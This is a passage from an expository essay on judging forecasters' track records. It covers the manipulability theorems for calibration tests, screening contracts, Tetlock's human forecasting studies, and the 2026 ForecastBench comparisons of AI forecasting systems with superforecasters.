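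The next step uses von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game where both players can randomise, if one player has a good reply to every strategy of the other, that player also has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. The theorem depends on both conditions. Hart points out that the same inference would be a fallacy in ordinary logic, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children.

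The proof also shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the forecaster's expected error down to 1/N or less, so 1,000 are enough for 10 percentage points and 8,000 for 5. A daily weather forecaster would reach 1,000 in under three years, but someone who answers one question a month would need 83 years. That long wait does little to protect the rice buyer, because with so few outcomes her calibration test is too weak to catch an ignorant forecaster anyway.

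### Why a cleverer test does not help

In 2003 Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a very wide class of tests, so the problem is not limited to calibration. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) sets out the result, which has four premises.

1. The test rarely fails an informed forecaster. Whatever process generates the outcomes, someone who forecasts with its true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95%.
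2. The test uses only the forecasts that the adviser actually made and the outcomes that followed.
3. The test reaches its verdict after a finite number of outcomes.
4. The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise.

Conclusion: an uninformed forecaster has a strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever happens.

The proof uses Hart's argument. By the first premise, a forecaster who knew the process generating the data would pass, so for every process there is a strategy that passes. The minimax theorem then implies that a single strategy passes whatever the process is. Researchers call a test *manipulable* if an uninformed forecaster can pass it this way. Shmaya proved in 2008 that the third premise is unnecessary, because the conclusion holds even for tests that use an infinite run of data.

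The theorem depends on the first premise. Suppose the buyer hires only advisers whose Brier score is below 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply to her rule, because an informed forecaster can fail it. If the events are as unpredictable as coin tosses, someone who knows this will say 50% every time and score 0.25. Her rule can screen out ignorant forecasters, but only by also penalising people who had hard questions.

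Knowing something about the process helps the tester, but less than one would hope. Sandroni and Shmaya consider exchangeable events, whose order makes no difference to their probability. Even if the tester knows that the events are exchangeable, an uninformed forecaster can still pass any finite test that rarely fails an informed one. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that works, but it also needs infinite data.

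In the simplest example, a tester can screen out ignorant forecasters because she knows that every event has the same fixed chance, independent of the others. She passes only those who state the eventual frequency from the first day onwards. An ignorant forecaster could learn that frequency later but would not know it at the start. The test works only if the chance never changes, so it would fail if a new minister introduced a rule that changed it.

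These theorems prove that a passing strategy exists but don't provide a way to find it, and Sandroni and Shmaya note that it may be complicated. This makes an elaborate test somewhat harder for a forecaster who knows nothing to pass. A calibration test lacks this protection because the method in the table above needs only a tally and a source of random numbers.

### Asking for the whole theory

One way out is to drop the second premise. The tester can require the adviser to submit a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give the chance of the next event after every possible history, including those that never occur. In 2006, Dekel and Feinberg showed that a test of such theories can be nonmanipulable. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and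 Sandroni also point out that if a theory gives a 50% chance every time, and the event happens in every period except each third one, no researcher could determine whether the theory had passed Dekel and Feinberg's test.

Their own *global category test* avoids both problems. It starts from a list of sequences, such as all those in which events stop happening after some point. At each stage, it marks off a set around each listed sequence, made up of the sequences that begin in the same way. It makes the shared beginnings long enough that the adviser's theory gives the marked sets, leaving out the listed sequences themselves, a combined probability of at most a half at the first stage, a quarter at the second, and so on. The theory fails if the outcomes are not on the list but fall inside the marked sets at every stage. A true theory has no chance of failing, because it gives this result zero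 probability. But a forecaster who draws a theory at random will certainly fail on some sequences, however the draw is arranged.

Those sequences form a large set only in a topological sense, so they may still be improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test is likely to catch an uninformed expert, and they don't confidently recommend using it. Given any finite list of processes, an uninformed forecaster can find a strategy that will almost certainly pass under all of them. The original test also needs infinite data, although Olszewski and Sandroni give a version that rejects theories in finite time. The adviser must also submit a full theory, and a consultant who supplies one percentage a month doesn't have one.

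### Comparing two advisers

The rice buyer has two advisers, and their disagreements give her evidence that neither record would give alone. Feinberg and Stewart use such disagreements in their *cross-calibration* test, which Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) describe in *On comparison of expert*. The tester collects the occasions when the consultant's forecast was 70% and the language model's was 40%, rather than all those when the consultant's was 70%. Bans can't follow both 70% and 40% of these forecasts, so at least one adviser must fail if the combination comes up often enough. An informed expert passes whatever the other adviser does, but an ignorant rival tested alongside an informed expert can pass only under a topologically small set of processes.

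The cost is data. If both advisers use the eleven multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%, there are 121 combinations to check.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a comparison that makes better use of each outcome. It divides the probability that one forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes by the probability that the other gave to it. This *likelihood ratio* contains the same information as the difference between their total logarithmic scores. If one forecaster knows the true process and the other doesn't, either the test identifies the informed one or the uninformed one's forecasts were close enough to the informed one's that the buyer loses little by relying on them.

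Both results assume that at least one forecaster in the comparison is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example where neither is. A fair coin decides whether it rains each day, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five days out of ten, the first forecaster has assigned that sequence about 135 times the probability that the second has. The paper's test converts this ratio into a degree of confidence. It would correctly rank the first forecaster higher, with over 99% confidence, even though both are wrong about the chance of rain.

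Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, report a further result by Olszewski and Sandroni in which two uninformed experts, acting independently, both pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data. The buyer can use a comparison to choose between the consultant and the model, but she needs some other reason to think the better one is worth following.

### Contracts that put ignorant advisers off

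A tester can also learn from which advisers agree to be tested. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract that pays a reward for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. Suppose the reward is $10,000, the penalty is $20,000, and the test fails an informed forecaster 5% of the time. The informed forecaster expects to gain $9,000 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an uninformed forecaster can expect to gain almost as much, so the tester learns nothing from an acceptance. If the test is nonmanipulable, an uninformed forecaster who judges offers by their worst case sees a probable loss of $10,000 and declines, though a less pessimistic one might well accept.

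*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) broadens the definition of an expert to include someone who knows how to find out more. The paper shows that if expertise consists only of what someone already believes, no contract that every expert would accept can deter a charlatan. Any belief a charlatan holds could also be an expert's, and the contract pays only according to reports and outcomes.

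Suppose, adapting their example, that the minister follows one of two policies, one with a 75% chance of a ban and the other with a 25% chance. An expert, but not a charlatan, can spend $5,000 on an enquiry that identifies the policy correctly three times in four. The buyer offers an adviser $37,000 to name the less likely outcome, ban or no ban, and the adviser must pay the buyer $80,000 if that outcome happens. A charlatan who thinks the two policies equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to pay $40,000 and declines. For an expert with the same initial belief, the enquiry cuts the chance of paying to 37.5%. She expects to pay $30,000 in penalties and $5,000 for the enquiry, which leaves her $2,000 ahead on average.

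The contract deters a charlatan who admits to having no idea, but not one who is sure of himself. A charlatan convinced for no good reason that the chance of a ban is only 30% expects to pay $24,000 and gladly accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs. They assume that advisers are indifferent to risk and that the buyer knows roughly how much an enquiry costs and how much it helps.

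Barreras and Riascos instead rely on an uninformed adviser's fear of a better-informed rival. Their contract pays each adviser the amount by which their Brier score beats the rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed adviser can't expect to be beaten, so with the bonus they expect a profit. An uninformed adviser who finds both 30% and 70% plausible can do no better than say 50%. If the rival knows which is right, the uninformed adviser expects to lose by 0.04, and so expects a net loss if the bonus is smaller than that.

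The contract works even with a single outcome, and the paper proposing it presents it as settling the debate, which seems too strong. The contract relies on uninformed advisers assuming the worst and believing that their rival might know the truth, and overconfident advisers do neither. The paper also acknowledges that two uninformed advisers who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus.

### Taking calibration away from the adviser

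If anyone can be calibrated, the buyer can calibrate a forecaster's figures herself. Hart (2024) gives a simple method in *Calibeating*, a lecture on his work with Foster. Whenever the forecaster states a figure, she looks up how often the event has happened after that figure so far, and forecasts that frequency instead. If she applied this rule to a long run of forecasts like C's, her own forecasts would soon be close to B's.

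In the long run, the imitator's Brier score is lower than the original forecaster's by at least the original's calibration error, a result Foster and Hart call *calibeating*. Ordinary recalibration fits a correction to old outcomes and relies on that correction continuing to apply. The imitator updates its correction after every outcome, and the guarantee holds for any sequence, including one in which the frequencies never converge. Because the final frequency isn't known yet, the imitator uses the frequency so far, which adds a penalty to its score that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T. The paper *Calibeating* (2022) also proves that a forecaster can beat another in this way and be calibrated at the same time.

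The method assumes that the other forecaster uses a limited set of figures and repeats them often. It also requires that those figures separate likely events from unlikely ones. Applied to A, who said 30% every time, it gives only the overall frequency of export restrictions so far. The buyer can't use a tally to sort the questions into likely and unlikely ones, as C does, so she should pay C only for that sorting.

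Hart's advice for testing experts is likewise to use the Brier score and not the calibration score, which would rate A and B equally.

### When the process changes

If a new minister changed the rule, it would ruin the forecasts of a consultant who knew only the old rule. The forecaster with the tally would be much less affected, because the guarantee of long-run calibration does not depend on how the ministry behaves and so still holds after the change.

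Vovk and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation comparing their defensive strategy with a forecaster who used the share of ones so far as the forecast. The data were 1,000 random rounds in which one and zero were equally likely, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. During the random rounds, the two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. After the switch to zeros, the defensive strategy's forecasts fell fairly quickly, while the share of ones would still have been about 25% after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the defensive strategy's forecasts rose but paused around 50% on the way up.

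This makes good calibration across a regime change weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. The guarantee also covers only the average over a long record, so the forecaster can be badly wrong for a while after each change, when a buyer most needs help. It gives the buyer no reason to expect the next question to resemble the old ones. Perdomo and Recht stress that such proofs neither assume a stable process nor provide evidence of one.

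Calibration that adapts is still useful to the people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that relied for years on an uncalibrated sales model. The purchasing team had learned to buy more than the model predicted. When a calibrated and far more accurate neural network replaced it, the company lost money until the team gave up that habit. If the old model had also been calibrated, the team could have taken both models' figures at face value and would not have formed the habit.

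### Prediction without understanding

Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, uses these results to attack the prestige of forecasting in general. He accepts that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it over some period, but argues it is provably false that someone who can predict a system must understand it. He notes that superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, recommend finding a set of similar past events, starting from the base rate, adjusting it for new information and checking one's calibration along the way. Recht thinks this is mostly bookkeeping and that a computer program could do it without a language model. In his view, forecasters can do well on both calibration checks and proper scoring rules without any model of the world.

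Foster and Hart say that calibration is so easy to achieve that nobody should be surprised to see it often. One of their examples is FiveThirtyEight, a site that forecast elections and sport. By June 2019 it had given a 10% chance to 107,962 possible outcomes, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart don't suggest that such forecasters consciously balance new errors against old ones, and they note that forecasters are also judged by their Brier scores.

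Recht's argument needs a qualification for the Brier score, because the guarantees for proper scores are relative to a benchmark. One guarantee that Perdomo and Recht discuss compares a forecaster's total loss with that of the best single forecast, chosen with hindsight and repeated every time. On the 100 questions about export restrictions, that forecast was A's 30%, so a strategy that only matched the benchmark would do no better than A and clearly worse than B, who discriminated between the questions. Vovk and colleagues likewise call calibration necessary but far from sufficient for good forecasts.

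Recht could reply that a program can be given that information, since his recipe begins with gathering as many relevant variables as possible. A program given rice prices and harvest reports might sort the questions as well as B did. It still would not understand the ministry, so he is right that its success would not be evidence of understanding. But it would have scored well because prices and harvests were connected to the bans, and it could not have learned that connection from a tally of its own past errors. The buyer could use the program as a reliable statistical adviser while the connection lasted.

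## Human track records where outcomes are few or slow

Hardly anyone has a long record of forecasting export bans, so the rice buyer may have to rely on what researchers have learned about political forecasters in general. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored such forecasters since the 1980s, and his projects give some idea of how much a good record on world politics is worth and how long it takes to build one.

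### Experts against simple rules

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock recruited about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each rated three possible outcomes of an event on a scale from 0 to 10. A question might ask whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. The project ran for almost twenty years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes.

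In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock, gives 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately. According to the review, about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several benchmarks that used no knowledge of politics. The weakest, often called the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave every outcome an equal chance, and the experts beat it only slightly. They did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did far worse than statistical models that forecast a variable from its own past values and from related variables. The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates,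 but neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made them more accurate.

The statistical models may not have faced the same test on every question. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2006) asks how Tetlock modeled the end of apartheid, which, unlike inflation, doesn't come as a series of numbers. Collins also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that Tetlock was harder on the experts than they deserved. Tetlock thinks many reviewers exaggerated the result. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees.

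The better experts differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explained most things by one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, while hedgehogs as a group would have scored worse than random guessing. When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%.

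An expert's calibration on one kind of question also partly predicted calibration on other kinds. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, list the correlations from Tetlock's data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, and calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. The buyer therefore has some reason, though not a strong one, to use a record on elections when she has none on export bans.

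### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won it with thousands of volunteers recruited online. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 109 days on average, so forecasters could build a record much faster than in Tetlock's earlier study.

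*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 forecasters and 199 questions from those two years. The forecasters averaged 0.30 on Brier's original, doubled scale, while assigning equal chances to every outcome would have scored 0.53. To see whether the differences between forecasters were luck, Mellers and colleagues ranked them after the first 25 questions closed, when they had attempted an average of 15. Over the rest of the two years, the 100 best at that point outperformed the 100 worst by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

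Estimates of how well individual forecasters' rankings last from year to year vary widely. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 from *Superforecasting*. Atanasov and Himmelstein report lower correlations for leaderboard ranks, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among people who traded in the project's prediction markets, ranks by earnings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18. But when researchers split the questions at random into two halves, forecasters' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.75.

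Random halves cover the same months, so anyone who followed the news closely in that period benefits in both. The questions change from one season to the next, and so does how much spare time volunteers have. The buyer wants to use last year's record for next year's question, so the year-to-year figures are closer to what she needs. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster who beat 90% of the others one year can expect to beat about 70% the next if the correlation is 0.4, and about 80% if it is 0.65.

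The project's best-known result is that about 70% of its superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in each year, kept that status the following year. By luck alone, only about 2% would have. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's account of the method, reports that they defied regression toward the mean two years in a row. But the project had put them into elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues found that teamwork was associated with better accuracy among ordinary forecasters. Some of the superforecasters' lasting success may therefore have come from their new teammates.

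Being a fox rather than a hedgehog had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy in Tetlock's study of experts, but only 0.09 among the volunteers in the tournament. Mellers and colleagues simply asked people whether they were more like a fox or a hedgehog, which may be a poor measure. But a consultant's claim to be a fox is also self-reported, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Forecasts over 25 years

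Tetlock had also asked a few people to make much longer-range forecasts. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

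Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally. That gave them 4 nuclear weapons specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, as well as 9 specialists on borders. They compared the specialists with the other forecasters, who were also highly educated, and with a rule that always stated the base rate. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used base rates calculated from what later happened.

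| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were better than the other forecasters at distinguishing countries that would declare nuclear weapons from those that would not. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave the changes that happened an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the 41% from everyone else.

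Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering principles behind building a nuclear bomb are much better defined than the causes of secession. They quote one forecaster who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

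The result goes against Tetlock's earlier view. In *Superforecasting*, he wrote that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". A sceptic could reply that the nuclear questions were obvious too, since anyone who read a good newspaper could rule out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists' advantage holds among the harder cases, even if these include only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. The three-country comparison is weak evidence, because anyone who predicts proliferation everywhere will do well on a list of countries where it happened. Their wider list is a better reply because it adds Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which did not declare weapons.

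They acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose between 0% and 10% for unlikely events, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of success, and the period turned out to be calm.

### How long a record must be

Averaged over the three horizons, the nuclear specialists beat the other forecasters by about 0.023 Brier points. Suppose the consultant has a similar edge of 0.02 over the language model. On a single question, luck affects the scores far more than that edge does. With forecasts of 70% from the consultant and 40% from the model, the consultant scores 0.27 better if the ban happens and 0.33 worse if it doesn't.

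The buyer can reduce the role of luck by giving both advisers the same questions and averaging the differences between their scores. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly what she would see if the two forecasts were usually about 15 percentage points apart on evenly balanced questions. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 0.15/√n.

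To pass a test at the 5% level, the average difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real edge to pass 80% of the time, it has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Statisticians call this 80% the *power* of the test. So the buyer needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440

questions. At one a month, they would take almost 37 years. An edge of 0.04 would need only 110 questions, and an edge of 0.01 would need about 1,760.

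A shorter record is still useful. After 50 questions, the better adviser would be ahead about 83% of the time, although the test would detect the edge only about 16% of the time. If the buyer must choose one and knows nothing else, she should choose whoever is ahead, but she can't be sure that adviser is the better one.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If one drought leads ten countries to consider export restrictions, an adviser who judges it correctly will do well on all ten. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

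n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the buyer's 440 questions are worth about 119, and the power of her test falls from 80% to about 31%. She would need about 1,630 questions to restore it.

The same problem affects the long-range study. Tetlock and colleagues tested the nuclear specialists' edge with 126 comparisons, from 42 questions about candidates at three horizons each. Pakistan's 1998 tests alone decided five of those comparisons, two from 1988 and three from 1997, so the average edge of 4.5 standard errors from zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

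If the differences at the three horizons always moved together, there would effectively be only 42 comparisons, and the edge would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The two lists contained 23 different candidates, most of which appeared on both. If all the differences for each candidate moved together, the edge would be only about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. The true figure is probably between 1.9 and the original 4.5, so the evidence for the specialists is reasonable but far from overwhelming.

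Because records take long to build, researchers have looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence tests help identify good forecasters when few results are available, but that past accuracy becomes the better guide as results come in. Another method, the *proxy score*, measures how far a person's forecasts are from the group's average forecast, so it needs no outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study that compared pairs of forecasters by their proxy scores on 30 questions. The one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. Proxy scores could help with a question about 2080, but they favor agreement with the group, so a forecaster who was right when everyone else was wrong would score badly.

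### Which questions and which people

A long record can still mislead if it contains too many easy questions. Forecaster B scored 0.15 on the 100 questions about crop exports. If B also answered 100 questions about whether Iceland would test a nuclear weapon on various dates, and said 0% every time, B's average would improve to 0.075. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries like Iceland for this reason. According to AI Impacts, IARPA chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%.

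Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by picking easy ones. The Good Judgment Project let volunteers answer any questions they liked, though they had to forecast on at least 25 in a season to be paid. Mellers and colleagues therefore adjusted for difficulty by subtracting the average score on each question from each person's score on it, then dividing the result by the spread of scores.

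Subtracting the average score of other forecasters can alone reverse a ranking. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.03 on easy questions where others average 0.02, and another scores 0.20 on hard questions where others average 0.25. The first has a much better raw score, but only the second did better than others on the same questions.

Scores also depend on timing, because most questions get easier as the closing date approaches. In *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a participant recalls changing forecasts a couple of days before a question closed, when the event had already happened or clearly hadn't. These changes improved the scores but required only following the news.

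Himmelstein and colleagues compared the simple adjustment with two that also allow for timing. One of these uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones and gives the more informative questions more weight. They tried all three on 326 forecasters and 188 questions from a later IARPA tournament. Scores on the first half of the questions correlated with scores on the second half at 0.36 for the simple method, 0.36 for item response theory and 0.40 for the other timing method, so the more elaborate methods made little difference on this measure. The forecasters had answered only 14 questions each on average, so even a perfect adjustment would have left a lot of luck in their scores.

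All such methods, including the one ForecastBench uses to rank AI forecasters, depend on others answering the same questions. If only strong forecasters attempt a question, an average answer to it will look poor. The consultant's private predictions about the trade ministry can't be adjusted unless someone else forecast the same events. The buyer could at least compare them with a baseline such as "no ban".

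She also has to decide how to treat questions that an adviser skipped. During the tournament, the Good Judgment Project filled each gap with the average score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group. Skipping a question was therefore safe, and forecasters had reason to answer only when they thought they knew more than the others. Someone who beat the average by 0.05 on 20 questions and skipped 80 would beat it by 0.01 overall. For their analysis, Mellers and colleagues left the gaps empty, so that person would look as skilled as someone who beat the average by 0.05 on all 100. Neither rule is wrong, but the buyer should find out which one produced the score.

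Forecasters drop out as well as questions. The first year of the tournament began with 1,593 participants, but the 743 whom Mellers and colleagues analysed had all taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Those who did badly may have been more likely to leave, and if so, the average score of those who stayed overstates how well forecasters do in general. Dropouts can also inflate other people's rankings. The participant quoted above says many poor performers had simply stopped forecasting, so their old forecasts went stale while others kept updating theirs.

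### Specialists or generalists with a record

The tournaments started a dispute about whether policymakers should listen to specialists or to generalists with proven accuracy. Much of the dispute concerned a claim that the best amateurs had beaten American intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined this claim in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). They traced it to an unpublished study that weighted amateurs' forecasts by past performance but analysts' forecasts by confidence. A fair comparison reduced the amateurs' advantage to 10%, which was not statistically significant. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a longer review, adds that the winner was the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts, so the result should not be credited to superforecasters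 as such.

Supporters of the generalists can point to the pandemic, when users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* does not conclude that specialists without forecasting practice would beat large groups of practised amateurs. On the other side, American intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February they gave Russian troops only a 15% chance of entering Kyiv.

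The generalists in the long-range study were educated people who had not been selected for accuracy, so the study doesn't settle the matter. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both superforecasters and specialists, but many of its questions concern outcomes decades away.

IFP's more practical argument for generalists is that a client may have no way to find the best specialist, even if that specialist is better than the best generalist. She then has to choose between a generalist with an unusually accurate record and a specialist who may be only average. This fits the rice buyer fairly well, since a consultant with three bans in thirty years can't have much of a record. But she would be relying on the generalist's skill at other questions to carry over to this one, which a correlation of 0.39 between calibration inside and outside a specialty doesn't guarantee.

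She may not have to choose between an expert and a forecaster. In a project on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, but experts who also had forecasting experience did best. If she can't find a rice expert with forecasting experience, she could ask the consultant to explain the ministry to a practised forecaster, then ask both for a forecast.

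## What the records of AI forecasters show

The rice buyer's AI adviser can build a record much faster than the consultant can, because a language model can answer 500 questions in a day and doesn't drop out of tournaments from boredom. By the second half of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were so close to top human forecasters in accuracy that the two main comparisons could no longer distinguish them. However, these systems do more than answer a typed question, and some of their accuracy comes from reading market prices.

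### How an AI forecasting system works

A forecasting system, often called a bot, usually uses one or more ordinary language models. The bot searches for recent news about the question, gives it to the models, collects several forecasts and combines them.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe two such systems. The AI company xAI let its Grok model search the web and run calculations, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The system from Cassi, a forecasting company, has more steps. It breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news on them, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

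Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots as well as people, gives its own bots only about 30 lines of instructions. Before stating a probability, a bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. Metaculus also reminds the bot that the world usually changes slowly.

Averaging helps because a model often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose it puts the chance of an export ban at 20% on one run and 60% on another. If a ban follows, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the combined forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If no ban follows, the separate scores average 0.20 and the combined forecast scores 0.16. The combined forecast does better by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. Averaging can't remove an error that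 every run shares, such as one caused by a false news report in all their inputs.

In spring 2026, Metaculus found that combining its two to ten best bots gave somewhat better forecasts than the best bot alone, but that adding many weaker bots reduced accuracy.

Some developers then recalibrate the combined figure. The AIA Forecaster's developers, for example, pushed its forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Cassi skips this step because it finds current models already fairly well calibrated. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

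### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing forecasting test that sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a computer generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. The other half are *market questions* from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Both halves count equally towards the overall score.

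The superforecasters in the comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the latest models have answered none of them. The institute therefore adjusts every Brier score for question difficulty. On market questions, it does this by subtracting the market's own Brier score, much as Mellers and colleagues subtracted the average score on each question.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute treats each score as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, and estimates all the parts together. It compares newer models with the humans through older models. If model X did 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on questions both answered, and model Y later did 0.03 better than X on other questions, the method puts Y 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. An error in either comparison carries over into the result.

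Since March 2026, the institute has published its scores as a *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. On this index, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9.

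The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, but accepted a reader's correction that it isn't. For a single question, the index is 100 minus the gap between forecast and outcome in percentage points, so it rewards exaggeration in the same way as the linear score. The rankings stay the same because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

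### The parity finding of July 2026

In October 2025, the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

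In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the tested direction, about 41% of the time.

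The two may still differ despite the p-value of 0.41, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and warns that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Such early leads can disappear. Four Google DeepMind models were ahead on that board in March 2026, but three had fallen behind by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

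The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July finding as evidence that AI systems equal or beat top humans.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, ten professionals with strong records on the site answer some of the same questions as the bots. In spring 2026, they had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

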